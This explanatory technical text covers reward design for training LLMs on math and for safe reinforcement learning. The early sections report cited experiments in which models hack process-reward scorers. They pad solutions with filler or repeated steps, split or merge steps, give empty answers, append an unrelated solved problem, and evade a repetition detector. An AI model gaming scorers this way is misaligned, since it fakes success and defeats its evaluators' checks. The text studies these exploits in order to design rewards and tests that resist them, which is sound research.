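The best-documented recent cases come from language models trained to solve math problems. A *process reward model* is a second model that scores each step of a written solution. During training, a program can add up these scores and combine them with a reward for a correct final answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives the objective for step scores as a sum over all the steps in a solution.

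They define the model's state as the question plus everything it has written so far. This text only gets longer, so the model never returns to an earlier state and, strictly speaking, there are no loops to test. Each step score is the signed change in a potential, which is the running total of the scores. The scores therefore telescope, but this doesn't prevent the model from gaining by repetition, because the potential has no upper limit and isn't reset to zero at the end. The model can keep repeating the same content, and each repetition adds to the total.

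Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported a severe case of this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of difficult math problems. To produce training labels for the scorer, they had a larger model continue each partial solution eight times and counted the latest step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. Harmless filler can easily pass this test.

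The trained model wrote more and more steps that contributed nothing. When asked to find the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with empty headings such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and went on to one-word steps such as "ready" and "nothing", which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Even these scores were positive, so every such step raised the total. The solution's return was 146.42. Since a step can score at most 1, the model must have written at least 147 steps.

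Gao and colleagues then tested the scoring without further training. They took a correct solution to a problem about sharing out 220 baseball cards and padded it with nonsense steps at the end, copies of a middle step, or copies of the last sentence. Summing the step scores gave solutions with the first two kinds of padding a much higher return than the original.

Two common remedies did not stop padding from raising the return. Subtracting a penalty for each step fails whenever a filler step scores more than the penalty. Dividing the total by the number of steps also failed, because added steps raise an average whenever they score above it. With enough copies of the last sentence, the padded solution still had a higher return than the original.

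### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two other remedies. Let rₖ be the score of step k in a solution with K steps. *Clip* chooses a threshold η and replaces each score with

min(rₖ − η, 0)

A step that scores at least η then gets zero reward, and a step that scores below η gets a negative reward equal to the shortfall. Since no step has a positive reward, the model cannot increase its total by adding steps.

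*Delta* subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The reward for step k is

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ if k is less than K − 1,
- rₖ if k equals K − 1,
- 0 for the last step.

The sum telescopes:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_K₋₂ − r_K₋₁) + r_K₋₁ = r₁

Only the first step's score remains, plus the separate reward for a correct answer. The table applies each method to three versions of a solution. The first has five steps that score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, like the opening of the padded solution above. The second adds three filler steps that score 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The third adds three copies of the first step, assumed to score as well as the original. The threshold for Clip is 0.5.

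| Method | Five steps | With low-scoring filler | With copies of the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.78 | 5.23 | 7.72 |
| Average | 0.956 | 0.654 | 0.965 |
| Clip | 0 | −1.05 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Both remedies prevented the collapse in training. The next table gives the percentage of MATH test problems the model solved. "Greedy" means it always wrote the most likely next word, and "sampling" means it chose words at random according to their probabilities.

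| Training reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus summed step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus Clip and Delta together | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The two remedies mainly stopped the step scores from doing harm. Together they raised greedy accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with rewarding only correct answers. The benefit was similarly small for larger models, and one seven-billion-parameter model's greedy accuracy on MATH fell slightly, from 76.42% to 76.00%.

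Delta's total telescopes, but Delta differs slightly from an ordinary potential-based reward. An ordinary signed change, rₖ − rₖ₋₁, would reward a step for improving on the previous one. Delta instead subtracts the *next* step's score from the reward for a step the model has already written. Learning algorithms generally credit each step with the sum of the rewards from that point onward, and Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta this sum is rₖ plus the reward for a correct answer.

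Each step therefore gets credit for its own score, and the scorer can still influence how the model reasons. A filler step can also look better than a real step if it scores higher. But its advantage is at most 1, however many steps follow, while a correct answer earned 5 in these experiments.

### When fewer steps score higher

Clip removes the reward for padding but can encourage the model to write too few steps. Since each step can only lower the total, a solution with one acceptable step does at least as well as a solution with ten. The reward for a correct answer has to keep the model from leaving out steps it needs.

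Robot designers had met a similar problem earlier. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes entries to a competition in which agents learned to make a simulated skeleton walk. One team added only penalties to the competition's reward, because positive bonuses had led its agent to pursue what the team called "fake rewards". The original reward barely penalized standing still, and agents would settle into doing that. The team multiplied the penalty by eight, which made the total reward for standing still slightly negative, and kept a reward of 10 for moving at the right speed.

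In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum of the step scores with the lowest score in the solution. They call this method PURE. Repeating a good step does not change the minimum. In the example above, the minimum is 0.93 for the original five steps, still 0.93 with copies of the first step, and 0.12 with the low-scoring filler.

To fit the minimum into ordinary training software, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score rᵢ by a weight:

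exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The weights add up to 1, and the lowest scores get the largest weights. As T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight. The steps up to and including the worst one are then credited with its score, and later steps get nothing.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same scorer under both the sum rule and the minimum rule. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. The scorer gave high scores to passages in which the model planned its approach and negative scores to mistakes in the solution, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. By step 80, its average score on five math benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3%.

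At training step 270, however, the model trained only on step scores began to exploit the minimum as well. It answered math problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The scorer gave these answers high scores because it judges each step using only the text up to that point. Like the peak rule for hazards, the minimum can never improve when a step is added. An empty or one-line answer therefore has an advantage unless something else in the reward requires a solution.

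Checking the final answers on a tenth of the training problems prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. Scores fell slightly on two of the other four benchmarks, so the results are stronger evidence that the checks stabilized training than that they made the model better at math.

Another form of collapse came from the *baseline*, the average that a training algorithm subtracts to measure whether an answer was better or worse than usual. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average score per step from every step, so an answer with more steps lost more, even if its overall score was the same. The model learned to put its entire answer into one very long step. Raising all the hazard levels has the same effect under the level rule.

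### Splitting and merging steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found both incentives in a single project, reported in *ScalePRM*. Their scorer is a language model that judges each step as correct or incorrect and then judges the whole solution. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward formulas.

One formula gave 60% of the weight to the verdict and 40% to the fraction of steps that the scorer judged correct. The model responded by dividing simple operations into many small steps. A problem it solved in 19 steps early in training later took 39, with single additions spread over several steps. If 8 of 10 steps are correct, the fraction is 0.8, but splitting those 8 into 28 raises it to 28/30, or 0.93, even though the two mistakes remain. Unlike a sum, the fraction limits how much the model can gain because it can't exceed 1, but it still rewards padding.

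Another formula, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, divided each step's score by the number of steps in its solution. It then compared every step with the average over all steps in all 16 attempts at the problem. With this formula, the model learned to merge its whole solution into one step.

Suppose there are only two attempts, both entirely correct, one with a single step and the other with ten. The single step has a score of 1, and each of the ten has 0.1. The average over all eleven steps is 2/11, or about 0.18. The single step is 0.82 above the average, while each of the ten steps is about 0.08 below it, for a total of −0.82. Training therefore favors the one-step solution, even though the step scores in each solution add up to 1.

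A third exploit, which didn't depend on the number of steps, appeared when Rahman and colleagues rewarded only the final verdict and placed no limits on the format. The model attempted the problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The scorer judged the added problem and gave full marks. With two of their three scorers, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. Allowing only one answer, with nothing after it, stopped this exploit. Training with the best scorer then produced a model that averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on known correct answers. A learned scorer can therefore be a good source of reward once the obvious exploits are blocked.

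### What telescoping removes and what it leaves

A more direct way to make step scores cancel is to reward each step for how much it raises the estimated chance of success. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish scorers that judge whether a step is correct from scorers that estimate its expected contribution to the final answer. A designer can use the second type to estimate the chance of success before and after each step.

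Suppose the estimate starts at 0.3 and is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 after the next three steps. The rewards are the changes in the estimate, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A filler step that leaves the estimate at 0.6 earns nothing. If a filler step wrongly raises the estimate to 0.7, the model gains 0.1 once, but repeating the filler earns more only if the estimate keeps rising. Splitting or merging steps doesn't change the total if the first and last estimates stay the same. Telescoping therefore removes the incentives behind padding, inflation and merging.

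Rewarding each step by the change in the scorer's estimate does not correct a wrong estimate at the end. If the model finishes with something the scorer overrates, such as an unrelated solved problem, it keeps the whole gain. The designer can prevent this by replacing the last estimate with 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The total is then the correctness of the answer minus the initial estimate. Because the initial estimate is the same for every attempt at the problem, the step rewards no longer affect which solution is best.

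Delta gives the last step no score, so its total doesn't depend on the final estimate. The total depends on the first step instead, so a model could gain a little if the scorer rates that step too highly.

If nobody can check the answer, the designer has to rely on the scorer. Pan and colleagues note that the model's writing moves further from the scorer's training examples as training continues, so the scorer increasingly has to judge unfamiliar text. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues attributes reward hacking with step scores to noise in the scores, which may come from having too few labeled steps to learn from. Cheng and colleagues mainly blame summing the scores. Their experiment supports both explanations. Changing only how they combined the scores postponed the failure from training step 25 to step 270, and the later failure came from the scorer's mistakes.

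Telescoping penalties also do nothing to discourage a loop, because they sum to zero over it. In language models, a reward for correct answers doesn't discourage repetition either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores in a run that also rewarded correct answers, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended with the right answer. Accuracy collapsed within five training steps. To prevent repetition, a designer needs a non-cancelling penalty for length or repeated content.

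### Searching for paying loops

Before training, designers can look for loops that yield a net reward. For a robot, the simplest method is to search logged runs for places where it returned to an earlier state and add up the rewards in between, using the agent's own discount. If the total is positive, they can replay the loop in a simulator two, five and twenty times. In an undiscounted problem, if the return rises by about the same amount with each repetition, the agent can keep collecting reward by repeating the loop. On a map with a few hundred states and no discounting, a standard shortest-path algorithm such as Bellman–Ford can determine whether any loop yields a net reward.

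Logs contain only the loops that some agent has already tried. To find others, a tester can train an agent on the added term alone, with no reward for the task, and let it run for longer than usual. If the agent's total reward keeps growing the longer it runs, it has probably found a loop. This test is useful for cleanup rewards, which look sensible until an agent learns to make messes so that it can clean them up.

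For a language model, the tester can pad solutions as Gao and colleagues did and measure how the return changes with each added copy. The experiments with PURE and ScalePRM show that the tests should shorten solutions as well as lengthen them, so the tester should also split steps, merge them, delete necessary ones, submit empty or irrelevant answers, and attach a second problem with its solution. None of these tests requires training, so the tester can repeat them whenever somebody changes the scorer or the formula.

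It also helps to plot return against length for correct solutions only. A rising line means the reward favors padding, and a falling line means it favors brevity, perhaps to the point of leaving out steps. Including incorrect solutions would blur the result, because models often write longer answers to problems they cannot solve. In the run that collapsed, incorrect answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones for 360 training steps without causing trouble. The warning came at step 361, when some of the *correct* answers became very long and repetitive, and by step 365 accuracy had fallen sharply. Cheng and colleagues saved a copy of the model only every 50 steps, so anyone monitoring training by testing these copies could have missed the warning.

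They also tried adding their repetition detector to the reward by giving no credit for correct answers that it flagged. The model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. A detector is more useful for monitoring if the training reward does not depend on it.

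## Putting a cancelling cost into a constraint

A designer who doesn't want to guess a penalty weight can put the hazard cost into a budget instead. A budget works by separating policies with a low total cost from policies with a high one. A cost that cancels may be attractive because the agent cannot lower it by going in circles, but a budget cannot separate policies that all have the same total.

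### A limit that every policy meets or none does

Suppose the step cost is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and nothing else. In an endless run with γ below 1 and bounded hazard levels, the discounted total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. If the starting state is random, every policy has the same expected total, and the constraint becomes

−E[Φ(s₀)] ≤ d

The policy does not appear in this inequality. Either every policy is feasible or none is.

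The robot starts at Home, where the hazard level is 0, so its total is always 0. A budget of 2 therefore allows every policy, including one that moves onto the Ledge and stays there forever, while a budget of −1 allows none. The budget of 2 is the more dangerous mistake because training will show full compliance from the first update, so nobody will have a reason to look further.

In a finite episode, the constraint can still limit where the run ends, unless the designer sets the final potential to zero. In the robot's 20-step task without discounting, the total cost is 1 for ending at Goal and 0 for ending at Home. Under a budget of 0.5, the best policy goes to Goal on half of its runs and stays at Home on the rest, for an average return of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−20) = −6. The runs to Goal still pass the Ledge, so the budget lowers the robot's average return without making its route any safer.

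### What the multiplier does

Algorithms that train under a budget usually adjust the multiplier by a rule like the one that Belouadah and colleagues use:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d))

where J is the policy's expected total cost and η is a step size. With an ordinary cost, this is a feedback loop, because raising λ brings J down. The loop can be slow. Belouadah and colleagues describe a lag in which the multiplier is too small while the agent is unsafe and then grows so large that the agent becomes too cautious. The starting value matters too. Achiam and colleagues found that starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simple simulated robot within its limit but could substantially reduce its return.

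With a cancelling cost, J stays at −E[Φ(s₀)] however large λ becomes, so each update changes λ by the same amount. Under the budget of 2, the robot's λ falls to zero and stays there. Under the budget of −1, with η = 0.1, it rises by 0.1 at every update and reaches 1,000 after 10,000 updates. The 1999 theorem implies that the best policies are the same at λ = 1,000 as at λ = 0.

A huge multiplier can still disrupt training. It shifts the value of every action on the Ledge by λ × 5, or 5,000, while the robot's two routes differ in value by 1. A neural network fitting numbers in the thousands may not represent that difference accurately. Belouadah and colleagues also make their correction stronger where the total cost changes little with the policy. The total of a cancelling cost doesn't change with the policy at all, so any change the algorithm measures is sampling noise, which it would then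 amplify. They clip and smooth the scaling factor, which limits the damage. Their theory avoids the problem by assuming that some policy meets the limit with room to spare, but none does under an impossible budget.

A similar failure can occur with a cost that does not cancel. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with a safe action worth 0, an unsafe action worth 1 and a budget of zero. The agent learns from a model of its environment. The model's training data contains none of the rare accidents that the unsafe action causes, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The real accidents raise the multiplier at every update, but the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action because its predicted penalty is still 0.

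According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a high multiplier at the optimum means the agent is giving up a lot of reward to reduce the cost. In both of these examples, the multiplier climbs but the agent gives up no reward. If a multiplier keeps rising while the measured cost stays flat, the designer should check whether the cost the agent learns from differs between policies at all.

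### Costs in recent work

Whether a designer can make this mistake depends partly on how a method defines cost. *SGPC* (2026) allows any real number, so a step can have a negative cost, or refund. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) require a cost between zero and some maximum. The most common formulation in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits the step cost to between 0 and 1 and requires a threshold of at least zero.

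The definitions that require non-negative costs rule out both the signed change in hazard and the more useful combination of a real safety cost and a cancelling term. A designer who adds a cancelling term to a method built for non-negative costs should check which of the method's proofs still apply.

The 2024 survey also gives the safety cost its own discount factor. *ProSh* (2025) does the same and notes that the cost's factor is often higher in practice, because meeting the constraint matters most. A cancelling term inside the cost has to use the cost's discount factor, not the reward's.

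### Adding early warning to a real cost

Many safety costs are zero until something goes wrong. An agent that pays 1 for hitting an obstacle learns nothing from a near miss. The designer can add a potential-based term so that the agent pays for approaching the obstacle and gets a refund for backing away:

shaped cost = c(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here c is the true cost, the one the designer wants to limit. Achiam and colleagues prove an identity which implies that a term of this kind shifts every policy's expected total by the same constant. If J is the expected true cost, the expected shaped cost is

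J − E[Φ(s₀)]

To keep the same set of feasible policies, the designer has to lower the budget from d to d − E[Φ(s₀)]. Suppose the starting potential is 2 and the budget is 25. If the budget stays at 25, the constraint becomes J − 2 ≤ 25, so the true cost can reach 27. The correct budget for the shaped cost is 23. If a factor β multiplies the potential-based term, it also multiplies the correction.

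An error of 2 is small next to a budget of 25 but serious under a strict limit. If the designer wants no violations and leaves the budget at zero, the agent may average two per run. The corrected budget would be −2, which looks like a mistake and which some software may reject. It is simpler to update the multiplier from the true cost and the original budget, and to use the shaped cost only to train the policy. The multiplier then follows the same rule as without shaping, and the designer doesn't need to know the starting potential.

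The correction works only if the constraint and the potential-based term use the same discount. Ray and colleagues limit the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode. If a designer adds a term with γ = 0.99 to that sum, an agent that spends 1,000 steps at an average potential of 2 gets a credit of 0.01 × 2 × 1,000 = 20, while an agent that stays where the potential is zero gets none. Under a budget of 25, the credit could offset 20 of the riskier agent's violations. No single correction to the budget can fix this, because the credit depends on the route. For a limit on an undiscounted sum, the γ in the potential-based term should be 1.

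A designer who puts the potential in the reward instead does not have to change the budget. Berducci and Grosu (2022) do this in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for a cart that has to carry an upright pole past a hanging obstacle. The pole must tilt to pass under the obstacle, but not so far that it falls. Their potential measures comfort and progress toward the target, while the cost remains 1 for a safety violation and 0 otherwise. The added term shifts every policy's return by the same constant and does not affect its cost, so the best feasible policy stays the best. Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, which *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses, also separate the reward for progress from the safety cost.

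In practice, a potential in the reward has the same strength throughout training, while the strength of a potential in the cost depends on the multiplier λ. The agent learns from r − λ × (shaped cost), so the early warning is strong when λ is high and disappears when λ is zero.

### Constraints written as automata

In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) use a potential-based term inside the cost. They describe a constraint as a list of forbidden patterns of behavior and recognize the patterns with a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, a program translates what the agent did into a symbol, and the automaton moves to a new state. The agent incurs a cost when the automaton reaches a state that marks a violation.

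One of their constraints forbids dithering, which in one dimension means moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. Detecting this requires knowing the agent's previous moves, not just its position. A move to the right completes the pattern if the previous three moves were left, right, left, but not if they were all to the right. The automaton tracks how much of the pattern the agent has completed, and Quint and colleagues add its state to what the agent observes. Otherwise, the same move from the same place would sometimes have a cost and sometimes not, for no reason the agent could observe.

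The cost of each completed pattern does not cancel, so it can discourage going back and forth. The early warning is a separate term. Writing q for the automaton's state before a step and q′ for its state afterward, the shaped cost is

G(q′) + β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q))

where G is the cost of a violation. The potential depends on how soon the agent is likely to violate the constraint:

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(T(q)/B)

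T(q) is the expected number of steps from q to the next violation under the current policy. B is a reference time, set to the episode length divided by the number of violations allowed. With 25 violations allowed in 1,000 steps, B is 40. The potential is then 0.25 when a violation is 80 steps away, 0.5 at 40 steps, and 0.84 at 10. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, going from 80 steps away to 10 adds 0.58 to the cost, and going straight back subtracts 0.59.

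Quint and colleagues estimate T from the agent's own runs and update it only between episodes, so the potential stays fixed within each one. The starting potential and the correction to the budget therefore change as the agent learns. Since Φ is never above 1, the correction is at most β.

Their experiments tested the memory and the early warning separately. In Safety Gym, with a limit of 25, they first compared a standard agent with one that also observed the automaton's state. Neither used the potential. The agent with memory accumulated less cost over all of training in 11 of 12 environments. In Point-Push1, where a simple robot pushes a box, its violations at the end of training were 4% of an unconstrained agent's, compared with 50% for the standard agent. The agent with memory also had a lower return (55% against 69%).

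Quint and colleagues report that the agent with memory had both a higher return and a lower cost over training in six of the 12 environments. If we count violations at the end of training instead, it did better on both measures in only four, so the evidence is stronger for safer learning than for a safer final policy.

The potential-based term helped much less than observing the automaton's state. Observing the state improved results at every penalty weight tested, while the potential-based term improved the return for a given cost only at small weights, where the agent's return was high and it often violated the constraint. That fits the theory, since the term can speed up learning but does not change which policy is best.

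On Atari games, they trained agents with fixed penalty weights and compared them with an unconstrained agent. With the settings that minimized violations, dithering fell from 0.12 to 0.0008 violations per 100 steps in Breakout, from 1.61 to 0.081 in Seaquest, and from 0.53 to zero in Space Invaders. The best settings for all three games included a penalty and the automaton's state, but those for Breakout and Seaquest did not include the potential-based term, so most of this improvement cannot be due to the potential. In three of the eight combinations of game and constraint, the settings with the fewest violations used the term.

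In tests on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the agent had both the memory and the potential-based term. A moderate penalty on dithering cut violations from 83 to 62 per episode and raised the return from 1,555 to 2,524, perhaps because jittering joints were slowing the runner down. The largest penalty cut violations to 17, but the return fell to 639.

### Spreading out a single stop signal

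A newer method learns the early warning from much less information. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) start with recorded runs in which a supervisor stopped the agent at its first unsafe step, if it took one. Each stopped run has a total cost of 1, and every other run has a total of 0. They train a neural network to predict this total from the run so far, and set each step's cost to the change in the prediction.

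Suppose the predictions after four steps are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, and the supervisor then stops the run. The step costs are 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.9. The method adds the missing 0.1 to the last step, so the total is 1. The budget needs no correction, because the first step's cost includes the whole first prediction and the last step's cost corrects any error in the final prediction. Gelo and colleagues prove that the feasible policies and the best multiplier stay the same however bad the predictions are.

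The proof uses plain sums, although the paper's learning rule discounts future values. With discounting, a charge counts for more than a later refund of the same size, so a safe run with a near miss has a small positive cost. The equivalence is then no longer exact, though that cost might be desirable.

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical region. Agents trained with the redistributed cost had roughly a fifth as many violations as those trained on the original cost, with no statistically significant loss of return. Redistribution left the true cost of each run unchanged, so the benefit came from easier learning. On the highway, an agent trained on the original cost estimated almost no cost until the last moment, even when it was dangerously close to another car. The estimates of an agent trained on the redistributed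 cost rose gradually as it approached traffic. They caution that the network learns which situations tend to come before a violation, not which actions cause one.

### Warnings without refunds

Achiam and colleagues also add an early warning to the cost, but theirs doesn't cancel. They limit

C⁺ = C + Δ

where C is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and Δ is never negative. In their experiments, Δ is a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Since C⁺ is never lower than C, keeping the total of C⁺ within the budget keeps the total of C within it too. The designer leaves the budget alone because the purpose is to make the constraint stricter.

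Δ penalizes the agent at each step by the current probability, so 100 steps in a place where the probability is 0.1 add up to a total penalty of 10. This gives even a fully trained agent a reason to keep its distance. If the designer used the same estimate as an undiscounted potential, the agent would lose 0.1 on entering and get it back on leaving.

Achiam and colleagues wanted this margin because their algorithm relies on approximations. They prove that after one update, the total cost is at most

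d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits how far the update can move the policy, and ε is the largest average difference, in any state, that the new policy's choice of action makes to the old policy's expected cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of ε is about 1,400, so an ε of only 0.01 allows the cost to exceed the budget by 14. Their agents did far better than this worst case. Measured by the true cost C, they nearly met the limit without Δ, and adding it removed almost all of the remaining excess.

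A margin like this can also make an agent too cautious. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent an incentive to stay under its budget and limit how large the incentive can be. If x is the estimated total cost minus the budget, they penalize x when it is positive and otherwise add

α(exp(x/α) − 1)

This is negative below the budget, so it rewards the agent, but it never goes below −α. With α = 0.5, a total 1 under the budget earns 0.43 and a total 5 under earns just under 0.5, so the agent gains almost nothing by becoming extremely cautious. It also cannot collect the incentive repeatedly by moving back and forth, because the incentive depends on the expected total, not on individual steps.

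### Lyapunov methods

Telescoping can also restrain an agent's route if the designer uses it to bound the true cost instead of replacing it. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give each state s an allowance L(s), which works like a budget for the rest of the run. The name comes from control theory, where a Lyapunov function tracks a quantity, such as energy, that a system keeps losing. The allowance at the start is at most d, the allowance at the end is 0, and in every state the policy must satisfy

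E[ c(s, s′) + L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

The allowance has to cover the expected cost of the next step plus the expected allowance needed afterward. Rearranging gives E[c(s, s′)] ≤ L(s) − E[L(s′)]. When we sum this over a run, the allowances on the right telescope to L(start) − L(end), which is at most d. The true costs on the left do not cancel. Any policy that obeys the rule in every state therefore stays within the budget.

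Chow and colleagues build suitable allowances from a policy they know is safe. In one version, L(s) is that policy's expected remaining cost plus an equal share of the unused budget for each remaining step. Suppose the cost of each move is the hazard of the place the robot enters, the budget is 6, and the known safe policy is the detour, which costs 5 and takes three steps. The unused budget is 1, so each step gets 1/3. The allowance is 6 at Home and 1 + 1/3 on the Ledge. Moving to the Ledge would need 5 + 1⅓ = 6⅓, which is more than the allowance at Home, so the robot isn't allowed to take the direct route every time, even though that route costs exactly 6.

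But the robot may take the direct route on some of its runs. The detour needs only 2 + 3⅔ = 5⅔, so a robot that chooses each route half the time needs exactly 6. Its expected true cost is 5.5. If the designer recalculates the allowances from this policy, the robot may take the direct route on up to three quarters of its runs, and after another recalculation, on up to seven eighths. Each new policy is closer to the best one and still within the budget.

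This is the main advantage over multiplier methods, which generally guarantee safety only after training has converged. But a cautious choice of allowances can exclude the best policy. Chow and colleagues prove that a particular choice includes the best policy if the starting policy is close enough to it, but they acknowledge that this condition is hard to check.

With neural networks, the guarantee becomes approximate. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extended the method to robots with continuous movements. One version replaces the policy's proposed action with the nearest action that satisfies the rule. Another, after some averaging, gives the same constraint that Achiam and colleagues use. In a simulated navigation task with a limit on the energy of collisions, the Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than a multiplier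 method, but every method ended up above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this partly to approximation errors and a limit that was too strict.

They then ran one of the trained policies on a real robot, which traveled 500 meters through an office with people walking around. It avoided the people and the obstacles, and sometimes stayed in place when it could not find a clear path.

A designer cannot tell from the word "Lyapunov" in a paper's title whether the method uses a Lyapunov function as a constraint or as a potential-based term in the reward. The reward term does not limit what the trained agent does. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists methods of both kinds.

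### Keeping the accounts

A designer who shapes a cost should log the true cost and the shaped cost separately. Splitting the potential-based term into charges and refunds also helps. The table shows three made-up policies, each with a starting potential of 2 and a final potential of 0. All totals use the same discount as the constraint.

| Policy | True cost | Charges | Refunds | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
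| Steady | 24 | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| Restless | 24 | 60 | 62 | 22 |
| Over the limit | 27 | 30 | 32 | 25 |

The true limit is 25. Someone who looked only at the shaped cost and forgot to lower the budget to 23 would accept all three policies. The restless policy has the same net total as the steady one, but its charges are ten times as large because it repeatedly approaches danger and backs away. This difference may not matter to the designer, but it shows up only in the gross figures.

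The log also provides a test of the code. In every run, refunds should exceed charges by the starting potential, which is 2 here. If the difference varies between runs that start in the same state, the program has probably left out a discount, mishandled the end of the episode, or changed the potential partway through.

Refunds can hide unsafe states even when the code is correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) notes that negative costs later in a run can offset the cost of an unsafe state, so limiting the total does not by itself keep the system out of unsafe states. The paper therefore tightens the threshold. A designer who only wants early warning can avoid the problem by judging safety on the true cost, without refunds.

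Quint and colleagues did this by reporting the violations that Safety Gym counted, and Gelo and colleagues by testing their agents against the true safety labels. Achiam and colleagues plotted C⁺ in their main comparison because their algorithm limited it, but used C to find out whether the shaping had helped. The true cost is also the only fair basis for comparing agents trained with different potentials. If the designer in the example doubled the potential, every policy's shaped cost would fall by another 2 even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

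## Choosing which total to limit: the average, the running total or each step

Refunds let a later step offset an earlier one in the same episode, and a limit on the *expected* total also lets one episode offset another. An agent whose total penalty is 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half averages 25, so it meets a limit of 25 even though half of its episodes reach twice that. As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes, a limit on the expected total does not guarantee safety in any single run.

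The multiplier cannot correct this because its updates depend only on the gap between the average cost and the budget. An agent that incurs a cost of 25 every time produces the same updates as one that alternates between 0 and 50. To rule out either kind of offsetting, the designer has to limit a different quantity.

| What the designer limits | Can a later refund offset a cost? | Can a cheap episode offset an expensive one? |
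|---|---|---|
| Average total | Yes | Yes |
| Average of the worst 10% of totals | Yes | Only among the worst 10% |
| Total of every episode | Yes | No |
| Running total at every moment of every episode | No | No |
| Average cost of each step | No | Yes |
| Cost of each step in every episode | No | No |

### Limiting the worst episodes

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the standard formula for the worst fraction α:

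CVaR = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes does not exceed. With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, a tester averages the ten most expensive. The agent that alternates between 0 and 50 has a CVaR of 50, so it fails a CVaR limit of 25. Some averaging remains, however. If nine of the ten worst episodes cost 20 and the tenth costs 70, their average is exactly 25.

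A CVaR limit also does nothing about refunds. The robot's undiscounted signed changes total 1 on every trip to Goal, so the average over the worst 10% of trips is 1 too.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming trained agents with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with a penalty limit of 25. They ran each agent for 100 episodes. In the worst 10% of episodes, the average penalty was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these agents also exceeded the limit on average across all episodes. The exceptions were trained with the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues. On one task, its agents averaged 19 overall but 139 in their worst episodes.

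Tetteh and Fleming next tried four stronger kinds of constraint, including two that used CVaR during training. With each method, heavier cost penalties pushed the return toward zero but left CVaR on the main task above about 130. The results were much better on tasks where simulated robots had to run without breaking a speed limit. Penalizing the predicted tail of the cost kept CVaR within the budget in every training run on three of the four running tasks. Penalizing the predicted average cost also worked on the two tasks where they tried it, so the tail measure was not essential.

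One suggested explanation is that a tail limit works when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Such episodes were common on the running tasks but made up only 7% of the agent's episodes on one navigation task. The explanation is plausible, but on every running task at least one method kept the tail within budget, and on every navigation task none did, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

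### Limiting the running total

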